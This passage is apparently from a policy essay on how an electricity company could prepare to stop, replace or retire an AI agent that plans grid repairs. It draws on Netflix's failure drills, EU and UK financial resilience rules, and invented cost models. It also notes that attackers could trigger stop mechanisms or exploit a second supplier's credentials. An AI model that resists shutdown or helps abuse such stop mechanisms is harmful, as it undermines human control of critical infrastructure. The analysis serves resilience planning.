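Netflix has rehearsed failures in its live service for years. Its program Chaos Monkey switches off randomly chosen virtual servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond to any problems. In July 2012 the company's engineers reported that the program had switched off more than 65,000 servers in a year, across live and test systems. Most of the time nobody noticed, but the shutdowns kept exposing unexpected problems, which the engineers could then fix. Netflix later began to rehearse the loss of a whole region of Amazon's cloud. When part of that cloud failed in September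 2015, Netflix had a brief disruption in the affected region and credited the rehearsals with preventing a worse one. This is the company's own account, and nobody can know how it would have coped without the rehearsals.

Kripa Krishnan, who ran Google's yearly disaster tests, wrote in 2012 that they exclude key experts and leaders to find out whether others can cope. The network company could do the same by not allowing its head of automated switching to answer her phone during the drill.

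The comparison with an AI agent fails in three ways. When Chaos Monkey switches off a server, identical servers take over the work, but withdrawing a model removes every copy at once, and the substitute works differently. A failed server is also easy to spot, whereas a substitute model's poor repair plan may look fine until the next storm. And an interrupted film harms nobody, so Netflix can experiment on live customers in ways a power company cannot.

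The drill's length also matters, since a four-hour drill would miss the warehouse program, which reads the schedule only at night, and a one-week drill would miss a report that the agent prepares each quarter. The company could start by withdrawing the agent from one district for a day in mild weather, then extend the drill to more districts and longer periods. The agent could keep planning without being able to act, so that engineers could compare its plans with the crew's and restore its access if something went wrong.

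A complete rehearsal should also cover retiring an agent. Bengio and colleagues leave retirement to future research but list what it involves, including exporting necessary data, revoking credentials, ending helper agents and background tasks, and preserving evidence for audits. The company could practise most of these steps on a copy of the agent.

### What financial regulators already require

EU law requires banks to make some of these preparations. Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, these strategies must take into account that the supplier could fail or its service could deteriorate.

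The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires a bank to have a documented exit plan for each such contract, and to review and test it periodically. The plan must be realistic and allow for long interruptions and for a contract that ends unexpectedly. Before signing, the bank must also consider whether embargoes or sanctions could prevent the supplier from providing the service. A bank that had done this properly for an American model would have been better prepared for the export order of June 2026.

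The regulation also requires a bank to keep enough skill in-house to oversee its suppliers, but not enough to do their work. A network company under the same rule could comply by employing an expert in AI contracts, even if none of its staff could plan a repair.

In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority require banks and insurers to identify the important business services they provide to customers and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the longest disruption or the most harm they could tolerate. Firms must assume that disruption will happen and test whether they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. They had until March 31, 2025 to show that they could stay within it. For the network company, the tolerance might be four hours to restore power after a fault, and the scenario might be the developer withdrawing its model during a winter storm.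 This approach seems better suited to AI than an exit plan alone, because it covers faults and government orders as well as the end of a contract. A plan to change supplier in six months would fail the test unless something else kept the service running until then.

Supervisors' figures suggest that many banks would find it hard to leave a supplier. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82 per cent of the critical functions that large euro-area banks had outsourced to external suppliers were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Of these, 95 per cent were also difficult or impossible to take back in-house, so both options were difficult or impossible for about 78 per cent of the functions. These figures combine difficult cases with impossible ones. In an earlier round of ECB data, summarised in Morgan Lewis'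 *Outsourcing and its risks are a top priority* (2024), banks considered only 5 per cent of critical external contracts impossible to move to another supplier and 20 per cent impossible to take back.

The figures come from the banks' own registers and cover the period up to the end of 2023, before DORA applied. They show how hard banks expect an exit to be. Only results from actual tests would show whether the exit plans work, and banks have little reason to publish those.

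Regulators have begun to apply these ideas to AI. In December 2025, BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, issued *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*, guidance on the technology risks of AI with a chapter on operating and decommissioning it. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the guidance covers exit strategies, portable models and data, and regular tests of contingency plans, and recommends deactivating outdated versions to prevent misuse. This is sensible for security, but a firm that deactivates an old version too soon may have nothing to return to if the new one fails.

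In October 2026, US regulators were asking banks how they could shut down autonomous systems, while the Bank of England and the ECB pressed banks to improve their recovery plans, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). European regulators can also directly supervise technology suppliers that they designate as critical. They designated 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Officials said in December 2026 that AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no date. Even if they were designated, each bank would remain responsible for its own continuity.

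DORA does not apply to electricity companies. NEPIC notes that operators of critical infrastructure have general duties to be resilient against foreseeable risks, and argues that the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has made a sudden shutdown foreseeable. The AI Kill Switch Act's weak provision on backups would not fill the gap.

### The fourth year with better preparation

In the earlier calculation, stopping the agent in its fourth year cost $70 million, so the company should do it only if the chance of a $100 million blackout was above 70 per cent.

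Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old scheduling program would cut the daily loss from $3 million to $2 million. A trained crew using the program would cut it to $1 million and save $2 million in retraining. As before, a tested second supplier could take over in two days for a one-off cost of $2 million.

| Preparation | Daily loss | Days to a substitute | One-off cost | Threshold for stopping | Threshold if both suppliers' models have the fault |
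|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | 20 | $10 million | 70% | 70% |
| Old program | $2 million | 20 | $10 million | 50% | 50% |
| Old program and trained crew | $1 million | 20 | $8 million | 28% | 28% |
| Second supplier only | $3 million | 2 | $2 million | 8% | 70% |
| All three | $1 million | 2 | $2 million | 4% | 28% |

In the ordinary case, where the fault is in one developer's model, the second supplier has by far the largest effect. The program and the crew seem almost unnecessary, as they lower the threshold only from 8 to 4 per cent. But if the second supplier's model has the same fault, that supplier has no effect, and the program and the crew lower the threshold from 70 to 28 per cent.

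Limiting the agent to half the network makes the worst outcome smaller but does not by itself make the agent easier to stop. Suppose the limit halves the daily loss and the cost of a blackout but leaves the one-off cost at $10 million. With no other preparation, stopping the agent would cost $40 million to avoid a $50 million blackout, so the threshold would rise to 80 per cent. If the planners from the other half could step in and reduce the daily loss to $0.5 million, stopping would cost $20 million and the threshold would fall to 40 per cent.

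### Why companies prepare too little

Suppose the program, the crew and the second supplier together cost $2 million a year, and a one-day drill costs another $1 million. Each year the agent has a 10 per cent chance of developing a fault, and a fault has a 40 per cent chance of causing the $100 million blackout. The company would pay half the cost of a blackout, and households and hospitals would bear the rest.

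Without preparation, the company leaves the faulty agent running, because stopping it costs $70 million and the expected harm is $40 million. With preparation, it stops the agent for $4 million. Preparation therefore saves everyone combined $36 million per fault, or $3.6 million a year, which is more than the $3 million it costs. But the company bears only $20 million of the expected harm, so it saves just $16 million per fault, or $1.6 million a year. It will therefore decline to prepare, even though households and hospitals would gain more than it lost.

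The company also has a selfish reason to prepare, because the developer or a government may cut off its access. Preparation would lower the cost of a cutoff from $70 million to $4 million. If the chance of a cutoff were 3 per cent a year, preparing would save the company about $2 million a year on average, enough to justify the effort. The suspension of June 2026 may therefore persuade some companies to prepare without any new law.

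Customers cannot count on the supplier to compensate them. NEPIC quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let Anthropic suspend access when the law prohibits the service and exclude its liability for the customer's losses. Some insurance policies cover such interruptions. They protect the company's finances, but the company still needs a plan for repairs, and it may be less willing to pay for a crew if it expects a payout.

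Managers' incentives make the problem worse. They have to budget for the crew's salaries every year, but the benefit may come only once in ten years, under a different manager. A competitor that skips the preparation can also charge less. A regulator could partly correct this by requiring a tested fallback as a condition of the company's licence. It could let the company recover the expense through electricity bills, so that households pay for a protection that largely benefits them.

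### Does a system that is easy to stop fail more often?

Each of these ways to stop the agent can also stop it by mistake. A breaker can trip on a busy day when nothing is wrong, and a permission can expire because a manager is ill. On the numbers above, with a 3 per cent yearly chance of being cut off, the preparation saves everyone together about $2.6 million a year more than it costs. Each day the agent is wrongly out of service costs $1 million even with the fallback, so three one-day false stops in a year would cancel the benefit.

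The company can reduce false stops by limiting what each alarm suspends. Most alarms could suspend only the agent's access to the switches and let it keep planning repairs for the crew to check. But the objection applies mainly to stop mechanisms. A fallback or a trained crew does not make the agent stop more often, and both limit the damage from every stop, including mistaken ones.

An attacker who can trigger the stop could also use it to sabotage the company by taking away its planner. The damage depends on how well the company copes without it. A long forced shutdown of its agent would cost the unprepared company $70 million, compared with $4 million for the prepared one. An attacker who wants to cause as much harm as possible therefore has more reason to attack a company that cannot replace its agent.

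Preparing a second supplier also creates new openings for attackers. The supplier holds another copy of the company's data, and its agent needs credentials for the substations. The company could issue those credentials only when it activates the second supplier, and require two people to approve them. That would remove one route for attackers but slow the replacement, perhaps by an hour if both people can be reached.
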